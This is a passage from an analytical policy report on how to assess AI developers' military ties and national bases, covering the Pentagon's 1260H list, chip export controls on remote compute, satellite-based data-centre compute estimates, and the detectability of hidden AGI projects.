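Rating universities as a whole causes errors in both directions. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by their military ties. McFaul and colleagues compared these ratings with their own contract data and found 51 universities that had won at least two AI contracts from the PLA. The institute had rated 29 of them "high" or "very high" risk and 14 "medium" or "low", and had not rated the other eight. Screening partners only for the top two ratings would therefore have missed 22 of the 51. East China Normal University, rated "low", had won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles perceive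 their surroundings.

A high rating can also mislead readers about individual scientists. Tsinghua University, with a "very high" rating, won seven of the contracts but is also a leading centre of civilian AI research, so most of its scientists may have nothing to do with the army. A contract tied to a particular laboratory is much better evidence. Contracts can also show what a university agreed to build, which a rating cannot. For example, Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won military contracts for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons, and for work on drone swarms and tracking fast-moving targets.

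Congressional investigators have used the same techniques on a large scale. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had found about 4,350 papers, published over two years, that involved both US Department of Energy support and a Chinese institution. They linked about 2,200 of these to China's defence research and industry. Some of the links are serious, including several to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, but the count gives these the same weight as links to a large university with a few defence laboratories. The other half of the papers had no such link, so a Chinese co-author alone is weak evidence of one.

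The same method works equally well on the United States. In an earlier congressional investigation, also described by The Washington Times (2025), investigators started with Pentagon-funded university research and then looked for Chinese partners. A Chinese investigator could stop after the first step and conclude that many American universities are part of the US military research system. Such grants were also the main reason the 2020 survey marked most American university projects as military-linked. A US Navy grant is at least as much cause for concern as a Chinese laboratory's single joint paper with a military academy.

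### The legal test for the 1260H list

The Pentagon must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until 2030 under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The list includes companies that nobody would call arms makers, because the legal test is broad. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), a listed company must do some kind of commercial business, operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and have at least one of two kinds of tie:

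- The PLA, a security service or certain other state bodies own it, control it or have an affiliation with it, which may be indirect.
- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Grounds for this include affiliation with the industry ministry, state help connected with military planning, an address in a military-civil fusion zone, or a licence for military production.

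Two of the state bodies are mainly civilian. SASAC manages the government's stakes in state-owned companies, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the technology and telecommunications industries. MIIT also oversees the Seven Sons, so it has military ties.

The June 2026 notice gives a sentence or two on each company. Some of its reasons are much more military than others.

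| Company | Stated tie to a state body | Stated reason it is a fusion contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco (weapons) | SASAC owns and controls it; direct affiliation with the PLA | Affiliation with SASAC |
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | None given |
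| Huawei | Indirect affiliation with SASAC, direct affiliation with MIIT | None given |
| Unitree (robots) | SASAC indirectly owns part or all of it | "Little Giant" status |

"Little Giant" is a government label for promising specialised firms. The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical and do not mention the PLA or any military customer or product. The notice also gives no details of any of the affiliations, so "indirect affiliation" could mean a shared investor, a research project or an official who sits on two committees.

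### Growth, withdrawal and penalties

The list grew from 134 entries in January 2025 to 188 in June 2026. Most of the growth came from subsidiaries. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counted 17 new parent companies among the 65 additions, and ten removals. (Counts by different firms differ by one or two.)

The Pentagon posted a nearly identical version of its final blacklist on 13 February and withdrew it within minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*. The Pentagon never explained why. President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, and the Pentagon published the final list on 8 June. The dates suggest the administration held the list back to avoid spoiling the summit, but nobody has confirmed this.

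A listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from trading with it. Its main direct effect is on military purchasing. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or firms they control. Cleary Trade Watch expected little immediate impact, given the kinds of companies on the list (*Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026). A wider ban on buying their products through other suppliers follows in 2027.

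The indirect effects of blacklisting may hurt a company more than the direct ones. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that a blacklisted company is more likely to be added to a separate Treasury list that restricts American investors. The Pentagon also cannot contract with anyone who lobbies for a blacklisted company, and all of Alibaba's registered American lobbyists, more than two dozen, dropped it soon after the announcement.

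### Denials, lawsuits and countermeasures

Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD rejected the Pentagon's claims. Alibaba sued in June. It said it had an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. It said it had to follow MIIT's rules, but so did every company operating in China, including American ones. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote, in a complaint quoted in WTOP News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). Alibaba also said it had sent the Pentagon detailed evidence after the February version appeared and never received a reply.

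The argument about MIIT is a good one about evidence. If every large Chinese technology company deals with the ministry, those dealings don't show which companies help the PLA. The argument may be weaker in court, because Congress wrote affiliation with MIIT into the law. The judge will have to decide how close a relationship must be to count as an affiliation, and could uphold the listing without finding that Alibaba supplied the PLA with anything.

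Other companies have challenged their designations in court, with mixed results. The phone maker Xiaomi and AMEC, which makes equipment for chip factories, sued and had theirs removed. The drone maker DJI lost in 2025 and appealed. WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company added in June, is also suing and calls its designation "the product of political pressure".

In July a judge temporarily exempted Alibaba from a rule denying Pentagon contracts to companies that share its lobbyists. In October a federal judge ruled that the government could not deny contracts for that reason alone (ChinaTechNews, *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The ruling makes it easier for Alibaba to argue its case in Washington, but the company remains on the blacklist.

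On 22 June, within weeks of the list, two Chinese ministries announced restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) described the restrictions as a likely response to the list. Ten companies in defence and rare-earth mining face Chinese export controls, and other measures restrict what Chinese government bodies may buy. Some of the targets are military suppliers, but the timing suggests that China was retaliating, so the measures are weak evidence of what the 56 entities had recently done.

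### What a listing proves

Being on the 1260H list means that a senior Pentagon official decided the company met a broad legal definition. Norinco's military ties were already well known, so its listing adds nothing. Alibaba's listing shows that the Pentagon claims the company has two links to mainly civilian bodies, but showing that Alibaba helps the PLA requires other evidence. The Pentagon may have such evidence and be keeping it secret, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they have never seen.

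The history of the June list also shows that policy affects publication. Alibaba's relationship with MIIT presumably did not change much between February and June, yet the company was off the list for those four months. John Moolenaar, a supporter of the list who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the designations "a warning to American businesses", according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). A government may have good reasons to warn about a company that could one day help an adversary's army, but such a warning is a judgement about future risk, as Anthropic's designation partly was, and not a record of past sales.

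Zhipu is on a different blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods or technology to companies on that list, which makes it one of the main tools of chip export control. Commerce can add a company for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, so a listing doesn't show military ties unless the published reason does. McFaul and colleagues connect iFlytek's listing with its role in state surveillance, including in Xinjiang. American officials said they added a CETC institute in Nanjing in 2022 because it was acquiring AI chips for China's military modernisation.

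A developer's absence from a blacklist proves even less about its military ties. The June 1260H notice lists neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu, although the PLA has sought both companies' models in tenders, possibly because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States. Omissions are much more common among ordinary suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data were under no American sanctions, even though the PLA had publicly announced at least two AI contracts with each.

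## Data on where developers, owners and computing are located

A project's national base is easier to document than its military connections. Head offices and owners are mostly on public record, and data centres, the largest of which can draw as much power as a city, are far harder to hide than dealings with an army. However, the evidence for a national base often points to several countries.

### Models, money and staff

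American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, and Chinese companies produced 30, up from 15 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) compared these counts with the report's investment figures. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, but these figures exclude any spending by the Chinese state.

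The American lead is less than 2 to 1 in notable models, about 7 to 1 in computing power and 23 to 1 in private investment, so quoting only one of these ratios can make the race look close or already over.

The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. Stanford HAI found that the number moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

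### Computing by country

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match a site's performance. The newest figures for countries' shares come from customs records. According to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

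An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of computing power and China 15%. That estimate came from a list of known computing clusters, so its difference from the newer estimate does not show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of the list as a lower bound because it covers only verifiable systems.

Smuggling makes China's share even harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Comparing customs records from both ends of the trade can also help. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

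Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This share is based on who owns the computing power, not where it is located. Epoch AI notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they train on, and most AI computing probably doesn't go to those developers. A national total is therefore a poor estimate of the computing power available to that nation's AGI projects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that customers can rent many AI supercomputers from abroad, so the host nation may not be the one using them.

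### From photographs and permits to a compute estimate

Epoch AI also tracks 99 individual data centres, most of them American, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. It thinks they hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate what each site contains:

1. They find the site through news, company statements or satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.
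2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into cooling capacity. This works because chips turn their electricity into heat.
3. They divide cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting. The result is IT power, the power available to the computing equipment.
4. They infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, then divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
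5. They multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and convert the total into H100-equivalents.

Air-quality permits help check estimates of a data centre's power demand. American data centres normally need one because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly install less. Grid operators' announcements of new demand and the size of a site's substation also help.

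At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

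### A worked case: Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's largest planned site, in Abilene, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the total power of each building at 147 megawatts, within a range of 139 to 190 from six sources, including the substations, the cooling equipment and company reports. About 103 of those megawatts go to computing equipment, enough for some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, which gives 127,000 H100-equivalents per building. The estimate for all eight buildings is 824 megawatts for computing equipment and 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

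The uncertainty in the site's IT power is smaller than the usual factor of 1.4, which would give a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts, or 103 per building. This supports the estimate but is not independent evidence for the satellite method, because the site's developer, Crusoe, had already published the same figure per building.

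The images were more useful for dates. In March, buildings 3 and 4 looked finished, but fewer cars stood outside them than outside the first two. Oracle reported a month later that only 200 megawatts were running, so Epoch AI dated the opening of buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Nobody has confirmed that the last two buildings are running. The researchers assumed that they opened around 1 November because earlier buildings had taken about seven months to open from a similar stage. If the last two are not running, the site has 764,000 H100-equivalents in use, a quarter fewer than the headline figure.

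Chinese sites are harder to measure. For Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI relied largely on satellite photographs of cooling towers. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks, which suggest the building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is a fifth of Abilene's power but only a twelfth of its computing, because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt. An analyst who assumed the building held the same chips as Abilene would overestimate its computing by a factor of 2.6, which is larger than the usual error in measuring power.

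Even a good estimate of a site's computing capacity may not identify who uses it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a Malaysian site with about 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times as many as Horinger, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Developers often keep their rental agreements secret, and photographs of a building's roof can't show who rents the chips inside.

### What each part of the base lets a government do

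| Part of the base | Powers it gives a government | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Inspect offices, compel managers, tax profits, suspend a release | Machines in other countries |
| Place of incorporation | Apply company law, demand records of ownership | Nearly everything else, if the company has only an address there |
| Owner | Give orders through the parent company, block or force a sale | Staff who would rather resign |
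| Staff | Grant or refuse visas, call witnesses | The model itself |
| Data centres | Inspect and tax the buildings, cut off the electricity | What customers do with the computing |
| Chip supply | License exports, refuse new chips | Physical control of chips already delivered |
| Customers | Set conditions of sale, fine the seller | A developer that stays out of the market |

The last two rows matter most for governments that want to influence a project based in another country. To do this, the United States relies on chips, and the European Union relies on access to its customers.

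### How American chip controls reach projects abroad

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so most developers outside the United States still depend on American chip designs. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can cover an item made entirely abroad if it was made with American technology, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. A chip designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence when one foreign company sells it to another.

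Until November 2026, US export controls on chips depended mainly on who received the chip. They restricted sales to China and to companies headquartered there, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a third country, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was a service that its export rules did not cover.

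Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to about 758 H100s.

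Under the rule, a foreign data centre needs American permission if it starts renting chips it already has to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers someone else training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Operators who already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

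Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, whoever the final customer is. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt and need only report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If an American company and a Malaysian one ordered identical chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor, only the Malaysian company would need permission.

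The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. Enforcement is a more immediate problem. A tenant at Nusajaya would cross the threshold by renting just over a thousandth of the site. No satellite could detect that, so American officials depend on operators to check their customers and keep honest records. Suppliers must treat an operator's refusal to share that information as a warning sign.

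Controls on physical hardware can also fail. In November, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, although the United States bans their export to China. The centre had links to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States has since blacklisted.

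### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based or trained the model. These developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and most of those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

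Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, restrict a model or order it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that earns a lot in Europe has good reason to comply, but one with few European customers can stop offering its models there instead.

The act is much less useful for controlling military AI, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the act, the Commission could ask OpenAI how it tests a public model, but would have no authority over a version that runs only on the Pentagon's classified networks.

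### Google DeepMind: a British laboratory with an American owner

The 2020 survey listed DeepMind as British. Its head office is still in London, but Google merged it with a research team in California in 2023. It is less clear where DeepMind does its computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists it only as a "speculative" user of Google's Nebraska site, which has the computing power of about 199,000 H100 chips.

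British officials can inspect and tax DeepMind's London office and decide which foreign researchers may work there. A 2021 law also lets ministers block the sale of a sensitive company on national security grounds, but it does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Officials have no obvious way to make Google keep supplying the laboratory with chips.

The United States has power over DeepMind's parent company and probably over most of its computing. Google also negotiates with the Pentagon, so DeepMind's military ties depend largely on decisions made in California. Britain's greatest source of influence is DeepMind's London researchers, because the laboratory would take years to rebuild without them. DeepMind is mainly American for military purposes, though its research could reasonably be called British.

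### ByteDance: a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned in early 2026 to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia that Aolani Cloud would own and operate. Aolani's investors include a Singapore venture-capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The cluster would have the computing power of about 91,000 H100s, more than all of Horinger, but a count by location would assign it to Malaysia. China's 10% share therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

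The plan was legal at the time because the chips would stay outside China and ByteDance was not on the relevant American blacklists (Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). It would now be about 120 times the licensing threshold. The Chinese government can give orders to ByteDance's managers but cannot physically control the machines. The Malaysian government can, and since July 2025 it has required permits for sending advanced American chips on to other countries. In November it told data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related companies that the United States had blacklisted (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

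The new rule is already affecting plans. One former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia might never materialise. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese alternatives, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Cutting off rented chips may slow these companies now, but it gives Huawei more customers and will leave the US government with less leverage if Huawei's chips improve.

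### American computing in the Gulf

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers. In May 2025, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. The host government would control the land and electricity and could seize the machines, while the United States would control the supply of chips and the developer's head office.

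In 2024 the US government used its control over chips to make G42 sell its holdings in ByteDance and other Chinese firms. According to The Decoder, G42 had to sell them to keep buying Nvidia chips and to receive $1.5 billion from Microsoft. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions involving only preapproved companies (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). How fast a site there can expand therefore depends on American officials.

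That leverage is weaker once the site is running, because a new chip embargo would not remove the chips already there or any copy of a trained model stored with them. Location also brings risks unrelated to law. During the war with Iran, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### When one country is enough

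A single country label is accurate for most of the largest American developers. OpenAI, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco and its largest data centre in Texas, where it uses chips owned by another American company. The label may become less accurate as more of its computing moves abroad.

A single country label is also good enough when a policy depends on only one part of a project's base. The new chip rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, which officials can usually establish from company records, and not on where its engineers live. But such a rule gives companies a reason to move their headquarters. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta tried to buy it, China's commerce ministry still announced a review in January 2026. Nobody could have told from the location of Manus's head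 office alone that Beijing might intervene.

A single country label for each project works worst for limits on computing. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, a list of Chinese data centres would leave out ByteDance's rented chips in Johor. Inspectors would need Malaysia's permission to enter the building and Aolani's records to learn who was using the chips.

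## Putting the sources together, and detecting hidden projects

No agreement yet requires Malaysia to let foreign inspectors into a data centre in Johor, or OpenAI to show anyone its contract for classified networks. Until one does, outsiders have to combine incomplete sources and decide how much they can conclude from finding nothing.

### The 2020 rule applied to the developers of 2026

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any military link, however slight. They reasonably argued that so few projects had links in 2020 that a broad rule was more informative than a narrow one. That is no longer true among the leading developers of 2026. The table applies the 2020 rule to seven of them.

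| Developer | 2020 label | 2026 label, same rule | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not exist | Yes | Pentagon award in 2025, cancelled in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Unspecified | Yes | Pentagon award in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Unspecified | Yes | Pentagon award to Google for its models in 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | Did not exist | Yes | Pentagon award in 2025, when it was xAI |
| DeepSeek | Did not exist | Unspecified | PLA tenders name its models, but no published record shows that it helped |
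| Alibaba | No AGI project found | Unspecified | On the 1260H list, which it disputes |
| Zhipu | Not on the list | Unspecified | Reported visits by people linked to a PLA cyber unit, purpose unknown |

All four American developers get a "yes", so the label doesn't show how they differ. Anthropic, which the Pentagon has banned, gets the same label as SpaceXAI, which has agreed to put its systems on classified networks. Anthropic's cancelled contract still counts because the 2020 survey gave LIDA a "yes" partly for an earlier program that the US Navy had used.

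The label separates the American developers from the Chinese ones, but a reader who saw only the third column might wrongly think that Chinese developers keep further away from their army than American developers do. The Chinese labels could also change easily. DeepSeek's would become "yes" if we accepted the State Department's unsupported statement that it "willingly" helped the PLA. Alibaba's might become "no" if we took the company at its word, since the survey accepted a project's own statement that it did not work with armed forces.

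### What a graded code would record

A better code would have one entry for each link and record its kind, depth, date, source and confidence. Depth could run from 0 to 4:

- 0: armed forces use or want the developer's published models, with no known help from the developer
- 1: contact, research money or a joint paper
- 2: sale of a general product
- 3: a version adapted for military use, or staff who work alongside the armed forces
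- 4: use in combat operations

The scale is only an illustration, and so are the scores below.

| Developer | Kind of link | Depth | Date | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sale of Claude, reportedly used to identify targets in Iran | 4 | 2024 to 2026 | Court ruling, press reports | High for the sale, medium for targeting |
| OpenAI | Contract that places engineers with the armed forces | 3 | February 2026 | Released contract | High for the promise, low for what followed |
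| Zhipu | Visits to its headquarters | 1 | Latest in August 2026 | Congressional report | Medium |
| DeepSeek | PLA tenders for its models | 0 | 2025 to 2026 | Purchasing notices | High for PLA interest, low for the company's help |
| Alibaba | PLA tenders for Qwen | 0 | 2025 to 2026 | Purchasing notices | High for PLA interest, low for the company's help |

The dates matter most for Anthropic. Its link was the deepest of the five, but the government has since tried to end it. The confidence column separates two claims about DeepSeek that headlines often merge: that the PLA wants its models, and that the company supplies them to the PLA.

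Separate entries would also show links that run through another company. *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, Poulson's report based on a leak, describes how Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to the government through its cloud service. The Pentagon's technical information centre planned to experiment with them. Poulson argues that the arrangement gave OpenAI income as well as deniability for controversial uses. A search for contracts in OpenAI's name would have found nothing at that stage.

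However, depth and confidence are matters of judgement, so two careful people could score the same link differently. Fitzgerald and colleagues addressed this by printing the evidence for each label in long appendices, where readers could disagree with it. A graded code would need similar appendices, and someone would have to keep updating it.

### Errors that the sources share

A missing record is weak evidence that there is no link, because records can be very incomplete, as they seem to be for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reports, less than half of its best estimate of the true total, 660,000.

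Shipment records can miss far more. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China over about three years. They were worth $13.4 million in total, which is only about 450 chips at around $30,000 each.

Differences in openness also distort comparisons between countries, because a country that published nothing would appear to have the fewest military ties. American award notices name the seller, courts publish their rulings, and journalists can sue to obtain contracts. Chinese tenders often name the product the army wants, but when the PLA announces who won, the winner is usually a contractor that has adapted DeepSeek's model, not DeepSeek itself. American sources therefore provide evidence about developers, and Chinese sources mostly about models.

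Lists and leaks are also selective because somebody chose what to put in them. Officials decide which companies to blacklist and when to publish. A leaker hands over the documents within reach, usually for a reason. C4ADS found that most of the buyers it traced had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. But it traced many of the chips through contracts, which state bodies publish much more often than private companies do, so the finding may exaggerate the state's share of the demand.

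### Where the sources agree and clash

Reuters, the Jamestown Foundation, CSET and two congressional committees all found that PLA units want DeepSeek's models, but they all relied heavily on PLA purchasing notices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the notices are misleading, for instance because officers name DeepSeek to seem up to date, all these findings are wrong. The evidence that the American military used Claude is better because two opponents in court both accepted that it did, and journalists reported it from their own sources.

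Estimates of China's computing power could benefit from the same kind of independence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two methods: one counts the chips China has obtained by every route, and the other infers the total from what Chinese models need for training and for serving customers. Smuggling would distort the first estimate much more than the second, so similar results from both would be reassuring.

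Some sources that seem to conflict address different questions. The Pentagon's stated reasons for listing Alibaba concern the company's affiliations, while the purchasing notices concern the army's demand for Qwen, so they don't contradict each other. Accounts do conflict over whether OpenAI's final contract included "minimal refusal rates", and only the signed contract would settle that.

### How much silence should change a belief

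All of this concerns publicly known developers, but a government may worry more about a project it has never heard of. A made-up example shows what a government can learn from a search that finds nothing.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain country has a secret AGI project. If the project exists, there is a 60% chance that it has left a visible sign, such as an unexplained data centre. If it does not exist, there is still a 5% chance that something innocent will look like a sign. Now imagine 1,000 such countries:

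1. A secret project exists in 100 of them. It leaves a sign in 60 and no sign in 40.
2. No project exists in the other 900. A false alarm occurs in 45, and 855 show nothing.
3. The analyst therefore sees nothing in 895 countries, 40 of which have a project. That is about 4.5%.

Finding no sign of a project has cut the probability by more than half. But if a real project would leave a sign only 20% of the time, 80 of the 100 projects stay hidden, and finding no sign lowers the probability only to about 8.6%. The result also depends on the starting guess. An analyst who began at 30% would still be at about 15% after finding no sign, even with the better odds of detection.

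The rate of false alarms greatly affects how much a sign of a hidden project should raise the probability that one exists, but has little effect on how much the absence of signs should lower it. With the original numbers, a sign raises the probability from 10% to 57%. If innocent activity produced such signs 20% of the time, a sign would raise it only to 25%.

A further search helps if it could catch what the earlier one missed. If two independent searches with the original odds both found nothing, the probability would fall to about 2%. Repeating a search of the same purchasing notices would leave it near 4.5%.

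### Two secret programmes

Silence can also raise suspicion, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a young nuclear physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his work on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. He found none, and the leading American and British physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov correctly concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. American physicists had agreed to withhold their papers, and the American bomb project was under way.

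The inference worked because fission had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so papers should have kept appearing. A secret weapons programme explained their disappearance better than most alternatives. The inference was not conclusive, since the war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. Stalin's government did not have to rely on it, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since 1941.

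The same method would be much weaker for AI today. Leading developers already keep their best techniques private for commercial reasons, so missing papers are normal. A sudden halt in papers on one sensitive subject, such as the mathematics of encryption, would be stronger evidence of a hidden project.

The Soviet biological weapons programme presented the opposite problem, because outsiders saw a sign of it that they could not interpret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. When anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. This explanation was believable because livestock in the region did catch anthrax, and some respected Western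 scientists accepted it.

The doubt lasted for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Satellites had been able to photograph the sites all along, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The problem is worse for AI, because the same building can switch from running a chatbot to doing military work within a day.

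### Buildings and electricity

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that the chance of finding a hidden data centre falls as the site gets smaller, with a fairly sharp change at around 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings that small |
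| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site for 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

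The main test of this is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

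Electricity records are another way to search for hidden projects. Data centres draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines cause false alarms because their demand is just as steady, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more readily. But a government hiding a project would have no reason to share it honestly, and a site with its own generators might not appear in a utility's records.

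These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, falls within that range.

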